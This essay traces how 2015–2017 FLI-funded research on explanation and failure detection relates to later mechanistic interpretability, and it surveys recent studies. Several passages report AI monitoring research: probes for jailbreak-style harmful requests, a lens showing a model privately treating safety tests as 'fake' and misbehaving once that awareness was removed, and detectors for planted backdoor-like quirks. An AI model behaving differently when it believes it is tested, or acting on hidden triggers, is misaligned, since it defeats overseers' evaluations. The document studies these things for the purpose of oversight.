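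Suppose two neurons represent three features, A, B and C, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are spaced evenly around a circle. If only A is present, with a strength of 2, the neurons' outputs are (2, 0). To read off a feature's strength, one multiplies each output by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the products. This gives 2 for A and −1 for both B and C, so treating negative results as zero gives the right answer. If A and B are both present with a strength of 2, the outputs are (1, 1.73), and the same calculation gives only 1 for each. The arrangement works well when few features are active at once.

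Nobody knows a real network's directions in advance. In 2023 and 2024 many researchers tried to find them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. For activations *x*, it calculates a strength *aⱼ* for each direction *dⱼ*, sets weak ones to zero, and rebuilds the activations as

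*x̂* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*,

where *b* is a constant. In the version used by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of non-zero strengths).

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Researchers call the directions latents and hope that each corresponds to one feature. They label a latent by reading passages of text that activate it. The label is an interpretation, so a latent labelled "sports" may respond to something narrower or to several things.

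### Testing a mechanism by changing it

A plausible label is weak evidence of what a component does. The field's characteristic test is to change the component inside the network and see whether the output changes as predicted. Dietterich had raised the possibility of such a test in his 2016 talk. A developer can easily find and change an entry on CoBot's map, but researchers studying a language model first have to work out which components matter.

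Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They first trained a more interpretable stand-in, with 30 million features in total, for the layers that process each token. For each prompt, they copied the original model's attention patterns and added correction terms wherever the stand-in's activations differed from the original's. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output, removed the unimportant ones, and grouped related features by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by changing features in that model.

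In their introductory example, the model has to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". It also shows a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not have responded this way.

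Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Some of their interventions are also stronger evidence than others. The researchers fixed the activations up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects within those layers had to agree with the graph. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

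### Known names and invented answers

Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study when a model will give a wrong answer instead of declining, a question close to Li's and Liang's. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked small versions of Google's Gemma 2 model about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. Their acknowledgements list the Long Term Future Fund, a Spanish ministry and the European Union, but not FLI.

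The researchers scored each latent by the difference between how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones. A latent active on 90 per cent of unknown names and 5 per cent of known ones would score 0.85. They chose the latents whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest, which excluded latents specific to one kind, such as films. The best latents were in the middle layers. The one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", while the one for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

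The researchers then changed the activations. Adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the residual stream,

*x*ₙₑw = *x* + *αd*,

has the same effect as making that latent more active. They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. It declined some of them without any intervention. When they added the unknown-name direction, it declined almost all of them. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly, and removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights reduced them a great deal. In a further example, the added direction made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.

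These interventions were strong, since the added direction was about twice as large as the residual stream. Adding any direction at that size might disrupt a model, so the researchers used ten random latents as a control. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

Part of the mechanism involves attention components that normally collect facts about a name and pass them to the place where the model produces its answer. Adding the unknown-name direction made these components attend less to the name, even when the name was known.

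When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the latents shifted this tendency only slightly. An overseer could therefore learn more from the activations than from asking the model.

Lindsey and colleagues found related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of the connections between them. Their graphs suggest that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a person asks the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. If the question contains a familiar name, "known answer" features become active and suppress the refusal. The researchers tested this account on several questions:

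| Question | Usual response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin (an unknown name) play? | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Strengthen "unknown name" features | Does not decline, contrary to expectation |
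| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a famous paper he did not write | Suppress "known answer" features | Eventually declines |

In the last case, the model invented an answer without any interference. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, so his name activated several of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. These features suppressed the refusal, although the model could not correctly name one of his papers. Batson, one of the study's authors, is less famous, and his name did not activate them. Like the image networks in the familiarity hypothesis, the circuit responds to familiarity, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the answer.

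The unexpected result in the third row counts against the simplest version of this account. Lindsey and colleagues also had to intervene strongly relative to the features' normal activity, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The study does not show how many of the model's invented answers arise this way.

Ferrando and colleagues measured how well an internal feature predicts errors. They looked for latents that differed between right and wrong answers, excluding questions that a chat model had declined to answer. The best latent had an AUC of 0.732, which is better than guessing but too weak for a system that has to catch most errors. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

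### Reading words a model has not written

The newest major study in this line concerns what a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for internal representations that were ready to be put into words, using a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer *ℓ* it calculates

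*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*₍final₎ / ∂*h*ₗ,

where *h*ₗ is the residual stream at one token and *h*₍final₎ is its final value at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change at layer *ℓ* would affect what the model goes on to write. The average covers 1,000 prompts, which removes effects peculiar to one context. Applying *J*ₗ to a model's activations and then converting the result to word scores gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce.

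Some of these words appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the copying, the list for the middle layers included "nine", and the list for later layers included "seven".

The researchers again tested the method by intervention. When asked to think of a sport and name it, the model answered "Soccer", a word already prominent in the lens. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Over many such trials, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

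That figure is less surprising given that the lens selects directions by their effect on output. In a more informative comparison, the researchers derived a representation of each concept differently, from the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that concept. They split this representation into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance, but exchanging it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore seems to have little direct influence on what it reports.

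An overseer could use the lens to look for considerations that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" inside the model, suggesting that it represented the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes misbehaved in ways it had not before. But the basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete, so finding no such words is not evidence that the model's written reasoning is complete.

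The study's title refers to a theory of human consciousness, and much of the discussion has been about that comparison. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report was still changing, partly because of their questions, while they discussed it with one of its researchers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work demonstrates neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and their evidence about reports and reasoning can be judged without settling that question.

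### Flagging harmful requests

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they ought to make better detectors. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on requests with harmful intent. They compared detectors that used latents with an ordinary linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly. A probe gives each request the score

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*,

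where the *x* values are activations and the weights come from labelled examples.

The researchers expected a detector based on a few latents to have an advantage over a probe on unfamiliar data. A probe can use every activation, so it can also pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less prone to this.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from different sources. Added jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request, made the task harder. Some harmful-looking prompts were also made harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar test set used jailbreaks and harmless requests that were absent from training, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

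The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Detectors that used a single autoencoder latent could not fit the training data. Those that used about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of this gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some relevant information.

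The autoencoders did help reveal misleading clues in the data. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, since the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers removed this and similar clues before the final test, so the linear probe's score depends partly on the autoencoders, even though the probe outperformed them. The unfamiliar jailbreaks were also existing ones that nobody had designed to evade the probe, much like the images in Li and Li's tests.

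Other comparisons had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 machine learning conference paper, reports that sparse autoencoders occasionally did better than standard methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to those methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh described their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether a model's internal signals could show that it is able to answer a question. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoder latents on data similar to the probes' training data. On four other datasets, both gave very uneven results, so simple probes are not always as reliable as they were in DeepMind's test.

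Smith and colleagues gave research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They based this on several disappointing results, their own and others', and stressed that the tool remained useful for exploring data and investigating strange behaviour. They were unsure why the autoencoders had failed. "Harmful intent" may be a human category that does not reduce to a few of the model's concepts, or the autoencoders may have missed the right concepts.

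### What the negative results count against

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether autoencoders break activations down correctly. In his view, even a perfect set of latents might not produce a better detector. He added that a linear probe hardly counts as interpretability if it serves only as a classifier and nobody examines the direction it finds. When such a probe wins, he argued, people should lower their expectations of interpretability in general, not only of sparse autoencoders.

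A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is something a useful tool should detect, and that the size of the gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. The team member also listed other failed applications and known defects, such as missing features. If the method were as good as people had hoped, good uses should have been easier to find.

The two sides agreed on more than this exchange shows. Marks accepted that there was now less reason to hope for a complete and accurate account of a model's computations. He thought that a rough account could still be useful, especially when developers know that a model relies on the wrong clue but lack the data to train it not to. His example was a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies and uses gender as a clue. He and his colleagues had removed latents related to gender, without needing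 examples that separated gender from occupation. This is close to the scheme on Dietterich's 2016 slide, in which a user deletes a feature that the model should not have used. But Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task had been easier than his group thought.

In this exchange, the DeepMind researchers also revived the phrase "unknown unknowns", which Dietterich had applied to the world, and used it for properties of a model that its overseers have not thought to look for. They still considered autoencoders promising for finding such properties. A probe cannot find them, because somebody has to choose the concept and label examples of it first.

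Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that recent evaluations may have underestimated autoencoders because they used clear categories, good labels and test data similar to the training data. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and DeepMind's test did use unfamiliar data. Goodfire's point about labels is stronger, since people overseeing a real system often have few good labels.

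### Unusual reasons for an ordinary answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the later research most similar to the work at Oregon State. It aims to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, without requiring anyone to understand those reasons first. For example, a model might normally approve loans because the applicant's income is high enough, but approve one because the application contains a phrase that somebody planted in the model's training data. The two approvals may read the same, but a detector that has learned what the model's activations look like during normal approvals might flag the second one.

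*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested the idea on models trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from a second group, such as Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and judging the sentiment of a text. The researchers trained the anomaly detectors only on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups. Two of the three researchers had a grant from Open Philanthropy, and the paper does not mention FLI.

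Many of the detectors were old ones. The local outlier factor had taken part in the Oregon State benchmark study. Another detector measured the Mahalanobis distance,

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average of the normal activations and Σ describes how they vary. This counts a deviation as large if it is unusual for its direction. Li and Li's detector did something similar when it divided each principal-component coefficient by its normal spread.

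Results varied greatly with the task and the model, and no detector worked well on all of them. The local outlier factor had an average AUC of 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. Several detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic. On Llama's population and sentiment questions, the average AUC over all detectors was about 0.5, no better than guessing, although the model had learned both modes. Features from sparse autoencoders gave almost the same results as the raw activations.

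The most encouraging result came from questions on which the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer. On Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUC of 0.84 for these questions, slightly higher than for those on which the answers differed, so the detector could not have depended on spotting wrong answers. It may still have responded to how the model represented the names rather than how it worked out the answer. An earlier version of the test used only two names, and detection became harder on most tasks when the researchers added more, so some of the early success had come from an accidental clue.

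Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm but need considerable improvement for dangerous applications. Their artificial quirks are also weak evidence of how an unplanned fault would look inside a model.

### How the two kinds of work compare

Li's detector is the clearest overlap between the FLI projects and this later research because, like a probe, it read a network's internal activations. By Marks's standard, neither the detector nor a probe counts as interpretability when it only outputs a classification. Li and Li went somewhat further with their pixel-averaging experiment, but they changed the image, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed features inside the model.

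The later studies also offer no guarantees comparable to the Oregon State theorems. An intervention can show that a feature affects an answer, but it cannot rule out other causes that the researchers missed.

| Work | What it explains or detects | For whom | Access needed | Test of correctness | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBot's spoken accounts | The route a robot took | Visitors and developers | The planned route and a labelled map | Whether the new account matched people's requests | Fixed rules tie the words to the stored route, which may itself be wrong |
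| Li's detector | Whether an image has been tampered with | A robot's control software | Activations in several layers | Images with known labels | None |
| Sequential feature explanations | Why a detector flagged a case | Analysts | The detector's estimates of how common values are | How many features a simulated analyst needed | None for the quick methods |
| Open category alarm | Whether an object is of a new kind | Scientists who check specimens | Anomaly scores for a clean and a mixed collection | Categories left out of training | A limit on the share of new objects missed, under stated assumptions |
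| Influence functions | Which training examples affected a prediction | Developers | Weights, gradients and training data | Retraining without an example; planted faults | None for deep networks |
| Search for blind spots | Where a classifier is confidently wrong | Developers and auditors | Inputs, answers and confidence scores | Labels supplied by people | None that it finds every kind of error |
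| Attribution graphs | Internal steps behind one answer | Researchers and auditors | Weights and activations | Changing a feature and observing the output | None |
| Linear probes | Whether a chosen property, such as harmful intent, is present | Overseers | Activations and labelled examples | Labelled data from unfamiliar sources | None |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Whether an output arose in an unusual way | Overseers | Activations from trusted examples | Models with planted quirks | None |

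## Documentary traces of continuity: people, citations and funding

Li's detector resembles a modern linear probe, but two groups can arrive at similar methods independently. Careers, reference lists and grants are better evidence of whether one kind of research led to the other. The FLI projects might have led directly to mechanistic interpretability, or they might belong to a parallel line of work that contributed to research on explainable AI and robustness. The FLI projects and mechanistic interpretability may also have shared only the aim of making powerful AI safer by understanding it better.

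### What counts as mechanistic

Part of the disagreement is about a word. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability", and the grant holders' work qualifies under some of them but not others:

| Meaning | What it covers | Grant holders' work that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations | None |
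| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals, such as its activations or weights | Li and Li's study of activations |
| Narrow cultural | Research from the community that formed around the term | None of the 2015–2017 projects |
| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI models | Also influence functions and sequential feature explanations |

Li and Li's work falls outside the narrow technical definition of mechanistic interpretability because they measured activations without changing them to see the effects. Some researchers want an even stricter definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early work in the field.

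Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of articles that he and his colleagues at OpenAI began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*. Most machine learning research then dealt with images, and interpreting a network usually meant saliency, or highlighting the pixels that had affected an answer. Other researchers were increasingly sceptical of saliency methods, and Olah wanted a name that set his study of circuits apart from them. In 2021, his colleagues at Anthropic compared their aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Robots' accounts of their routes and anomaly detectors played no part in this argument.

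The term changed meaning when Olah's colleagues moved from images to language models in 2021. Researchers in language processing had been studying the internals of such models since about 2016 and had run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field, drawn by the argument that understanding language models could reduce an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, which the older community seldom read.

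By then, whether work was labelled mechanistic often depended on who had done it. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. A popular guide called the technique mechanistic but did not apply that label to the 2022 paper it credited with the technique. Two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Many of the older researchers have since adopted the label, partly because students and funders look for it.

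### Where the people went

Alan Fern, Dietterich's co-author on most of the Oregon State papers, moved towards research on explanation. In 2017 Oregon State University announced that eight of its computer science professors, led by Fern, had won $6.5 million over four years from DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme. This equals the total that FLI's programme page lists for all 37 of its teams, and is about 20 times what Dietterich and Li together received from FLI.

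The team planned to train artificial players of the strategy game StarCraft that would explain their decisions to people in sentences and pictures. It would later move on to applications chosen by DARPA, possibly including robots and drones. Fern said explanations were needed because nobody would use such systems for critical tasks without trusting them. The plan resembled Veloso's 2015 proposal to FLI. Both projects aimed to build systems that could explain themselves, whereas Olah's group examined a network that produced no explanations.

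The announcement names only Fern, so it is unclear whether Li and Dietterich were among the eight. The team did include specialists in computer vision, Li's field, and Dietterich thanked DARPA in his 2021 slides. DARPA had helped pay for the group's 2013 benchmark study two years before FLI gave the group any money, so FLI's funding did not necessarily lead to DARPA's later funding. DARPA also chose teams at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, where Veloso and Liang worked, but it is unclear from the announcement whose teams they were.

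Veloso later moved to the bank JPMorgan to lead its AI research. Dietterich's slides also list the later affiliations of six student collaborators. Si Liu, lead author of the open category detection paper, had gone to the Fred Hutchinson cancer centre, and Risheek Garrepalli to the chip maker Nvidia. Two others had joined the research institute SRI and the security company eSentire, and one was still at Oregon State. The group does not appear to have moved together into interpretability, though employers' names are weak evidence of what people work on.

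The sixth, Dan Hendrycks, is the clearest personal link. He co-wrote the open category paper and the Outlier Exposure paper, and FLI money supported both. By 2021 he was at Berkeley, where he and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote a research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It set out four problems, including "robustness", which meant withstanding hazards, and "monitoring", which meant identifying them. Dietterich's alarms for unfamiliar objects would fit easily under monitoring.

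In 2023 Hendrycks and his co-authors worked on what they called representation engineering, which looks for directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts and uses them to control the model's behaviour. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) count such work as part of the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. So at least one person went from FLI-funded research to mechanistic interpretability in a broad sense. But his interest in networks' mistakes did not begin with FLI, since he had already worked on the softmax baseline outside the FLI round.

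As a student at Stanford, Steinhardt worked with Liang on a paper on estimating a model's error rate without labels, one of those Kumar lists under Liang's FLI grant. He later co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

Max Tegmark, one of FLI's founders, is another link. He helped write the research priorities of 2015. By 2024 he had co-organised two workshop series or meetings on mechanistic interpretability, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe's references, and he co-wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues. This shows that someone who had promoted the 2015 programme later took up the new field, but not that the field used the programme's results.

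The visual line of research Olah worked on was under way before any FLI team had a result to pass on. In January 2015 he published an essay on visualising what networks represent, and in June he and two colleagues at Google published a widely read post of images generated by networks. FLI announced its grants in July. In *Zoom In*, Olah dates his first attempts to explain neurons through their weights to 2018 and says that all of the group's work on its main image network is indebted to Alex Mordvintsev, a co-author of the June post.

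### A paper by people from both sides

If ideas passed from Liang's group to Olah's, the most likely place to find them is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Olah and Steinhardt wrote with Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) announced the paper as a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. He complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. FLI paid for a small part of the paper through Christiano's grant from the 2015 round, which was not one of the five on explanation and failure detection.

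The paper proposes five research problems. One of them, robustness to distributional change, is very close to Liang's FLI proposal. A system should perform well on inputs unlike its training data, or at least detect when it is performing badly. The authors had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make mistakes with high confidence on noisy ones. They discuss Steinhardt and Liang's method of estimating error without labels as one possible remedy, and cite the unanimous parser as an example of research that identifies which part of a model's answer is uncertain.

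"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives transparency a single line near the end, in a list of six related topics that also includes privacy and fairness. The line reads, "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?" and cites four works on visualising networks, two of which Olah wrote or co-wrote. The paper predicts that the six topics will overlap fruitfully with its five problems but does not say how. Although Olah and Steinhardt were co-authors, the paper treats knowing when a model is wrong and understanding its internal workings as separate subjects.

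The reference list contains nothing by Veloso, Fuxin Li or Dietterich. This means little, because the paper came out in June 2016 and Li and Li did not release theirs until December. The only work by Weld on the list is a 1994 call for software agents that do no harm, which is unrelated to his later research on classifiers' blind spots.

The two circles also met in person. Amodei (2017) presented the five problems in *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*, a set of slides on FLI's website dated 4 January 2017. His talk was about testing safety problems in video games, and his list did not include transparency. The teams of Veloso, Li and Dietterich prepared workshop slides that month, quite possibly for the same event.

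### Reference lists

*Zoom In* has 44 references, none of them to a paper by any of the five FLI investigators. They are mainly to work on network visualisation, neuroscience and what individual neurons respond to. One is to a 2015 paper on unrecognisable images that networks classify with confidence. Li and Li used the same kind of image in the test that looked hardest but turned out to be easiest. The two groups had therefore read some of the same literature, but Li and Li wanted to detect such images, while Olah's group was interested in what generated images reveal about a network.

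The acknowledgements of *Zoom In* suggest a link to the FLI projects more strongly than its references do. Olah thanks several dozen people for support and comments, including Steinhardt, Amodei and Roger Grosse, who later led Anthropic's study of influence functions. He also thanks Daniel Dewey, who had helped write FLI's research priorities and had since handled AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy. These people could have told Olah about the FLI projects, but the acknowledgements don't show what they discussed with him.

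Sharkey and colleagues do cite Koh and Liang's paper on influence functions in their 2025 review, which divides interpretability research into three threads. In the oldest, researchers built models that were easy to understand and measured how sensitive they were to their inputs and training data. The review places influence functions in this thread, citing a 1974 statistical paper alongside Koh and Liang's. In the second, researchers asked why a model had made a particular decision. This thread includes LIME, the highlighting method that Bansal and colleagues tested on people. In the third, mechanistic interpretability, researchers ask how a model solves a whole class of problems.

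So the review cites an FLI-funded paper to explain what mechanistic interpretability is not. Its account of the three threads mentions no other FLI-funded paper. It does, however, cite a later design by Koh and colleagues in which a network first predicts named concepts and then bases its answer on them.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, offer a much more generous history. They argue that a good deal of research belongs to the field's past even though it predates the name. They go back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 experiments on how networks represent concepts, and to attempts in the 1990s to extract simple step-by-step machines from trained networks. Yet their history does not mention any of the FLI projects. (It cites a "Li et al., 2016", but that is a study of language networks and not the detector by Li and Li.)

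This omission is somewhat better evidence than the one in *Zoom In*, because Barez and colleagues were looking for forerunners. But they were writing about the inside of neural networks, so an account of CoBot's route or a benchmark for Isolation Forest would have been out of place. Only the absence of Li and Li's detector is surprising.

### What a missing citation can prove

A missing citation is evidence against influence only to the extent that authors usually cite what influenced them. Suppose they cite 60 per cent of the papers that influenced them and 2 per cent of irrelevant ones, and that the initial probability of influence is 50 per cent. A missing citation lowers that probability to 29 per cent. If they cite 20 per cent of their influences instead, the probability falls only to 45 per cent.

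Some evidence suggests that citation habits in this field were poor. Saphra and Wiegreffe collect public complaints from language researchers that newcomers were reinventing tools such as probing. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the 2018 workshop, wrote that the 2023 paper on representation engineering, which Hendrycks co-wrote, overlooked a large body of work from the previous five years. If researchers missed close precedents on the same kinds of model, they could easily have missed a 2016 detector for image networks. They may also have picked up an idea from the detector second-hand without knowing the source.

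The missing citations show only that Olah did not present the FLI projects as a foundation for *Zoom In*, and that neither did later writers who had good reason to list the field's foundations. A claim of direct descent needs other evidence, such as shared code, a letter or a researcher's recollection. Even a citation would not have been enough by itself, as the 2025 review's treatment of Koh and Liang shows.

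### Who paid afterwards

The funding shows more continuity than the citations do. Open Philanthropy had contributed to FLI's 2015 grant round, and in May 2017 it awarded Liang $1,337,600 over four years, more than five times his FLI grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, the money was for Liang and about three graduate students, and he planned to spend a fifth of his research time on the work.

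Liang proposed to work on resistance to adversarial attacks, checking that learning systems are correctly implemented, "knowing what you don't know", and giving systems instructions in ordinary language. Interpretability was not among these topics, although he and Koh published their paper on influence functions that same year. So at this point Liang was continuing the research he had proposed to FLI, and a funder worried about advanced AI wanted more of it.

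Dewey was the grant's investigator. He and his advisers disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most, but they preferred to leave the agenda open and keep talking. According to the grant page, Liang had once persuaded Dewey that a line of research he initially doubted was likely to be useful. Open Philanthropy also wanted the grant to bring younger researchers into AI safety. A programme like that may have effects through the people it trains that would not appear in any one paper's citations.

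Funding for mechanistic interpretability came later, partly from the same sources. Saphra and Wiegreffe name Open Philanthropy, FLI and the Long Term Future Fund among the charities that have together given millions for it. The 2025 review was prepared on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder. Companies have mattered at least as much, because OpenAI and then Anthropic employed the people who started the field.

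Shared funders are weak evidence of shared methods, because a funder with one concern may support many unrelated responses to it, as FLI did in 2015. The grants do document a motive that lasted, since many people who took up mechanistic interpretability after 2021 shared FLI's concern about very advanced AI.

### Ancestor, parallel line or shared motive

For most of the FLI projects, the records best support a line of development parallel to the circuits work of Olah's group. Fern moved from anomaly detection to DARPA's programme on explainable AI, Liang got further support for work on robustness and calibrated confidence, and Hendrycks and Steinhardt made the detection of unfamiliar inputs part of a general agenda for machine-learning safety. The two lines of work did not depend on each other.

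A shared motive is compatible with this and explains why the same names recur in acknowledgements and grant records. It also fits a difference in standards that Olah described in *Zoom In*. He wrote that some researchers want benchmarks for interpretability and others want user studies. The Oregon State group had built benchmarks, and Weld's group had studied users. Olah proposed treating a network as a biologist treats an organism, making claims about its parts that an experiment could disprove. For instance, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

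The case for direct descent is strongest for influence functions, an older statistical method that Koh and Liang developed for modern networks, partly with FLI's money. Researchers at Anthropic later scaled the method up to large language models, and Barez and colleagues now give training-data attribution its own chapter in their survey of mechanistic interpretability. Only a year before that survey, however, Sharkey and colleagues had placed the method outside the field, so part of this continuity comes from a change in where researchers draw the field's boundary.
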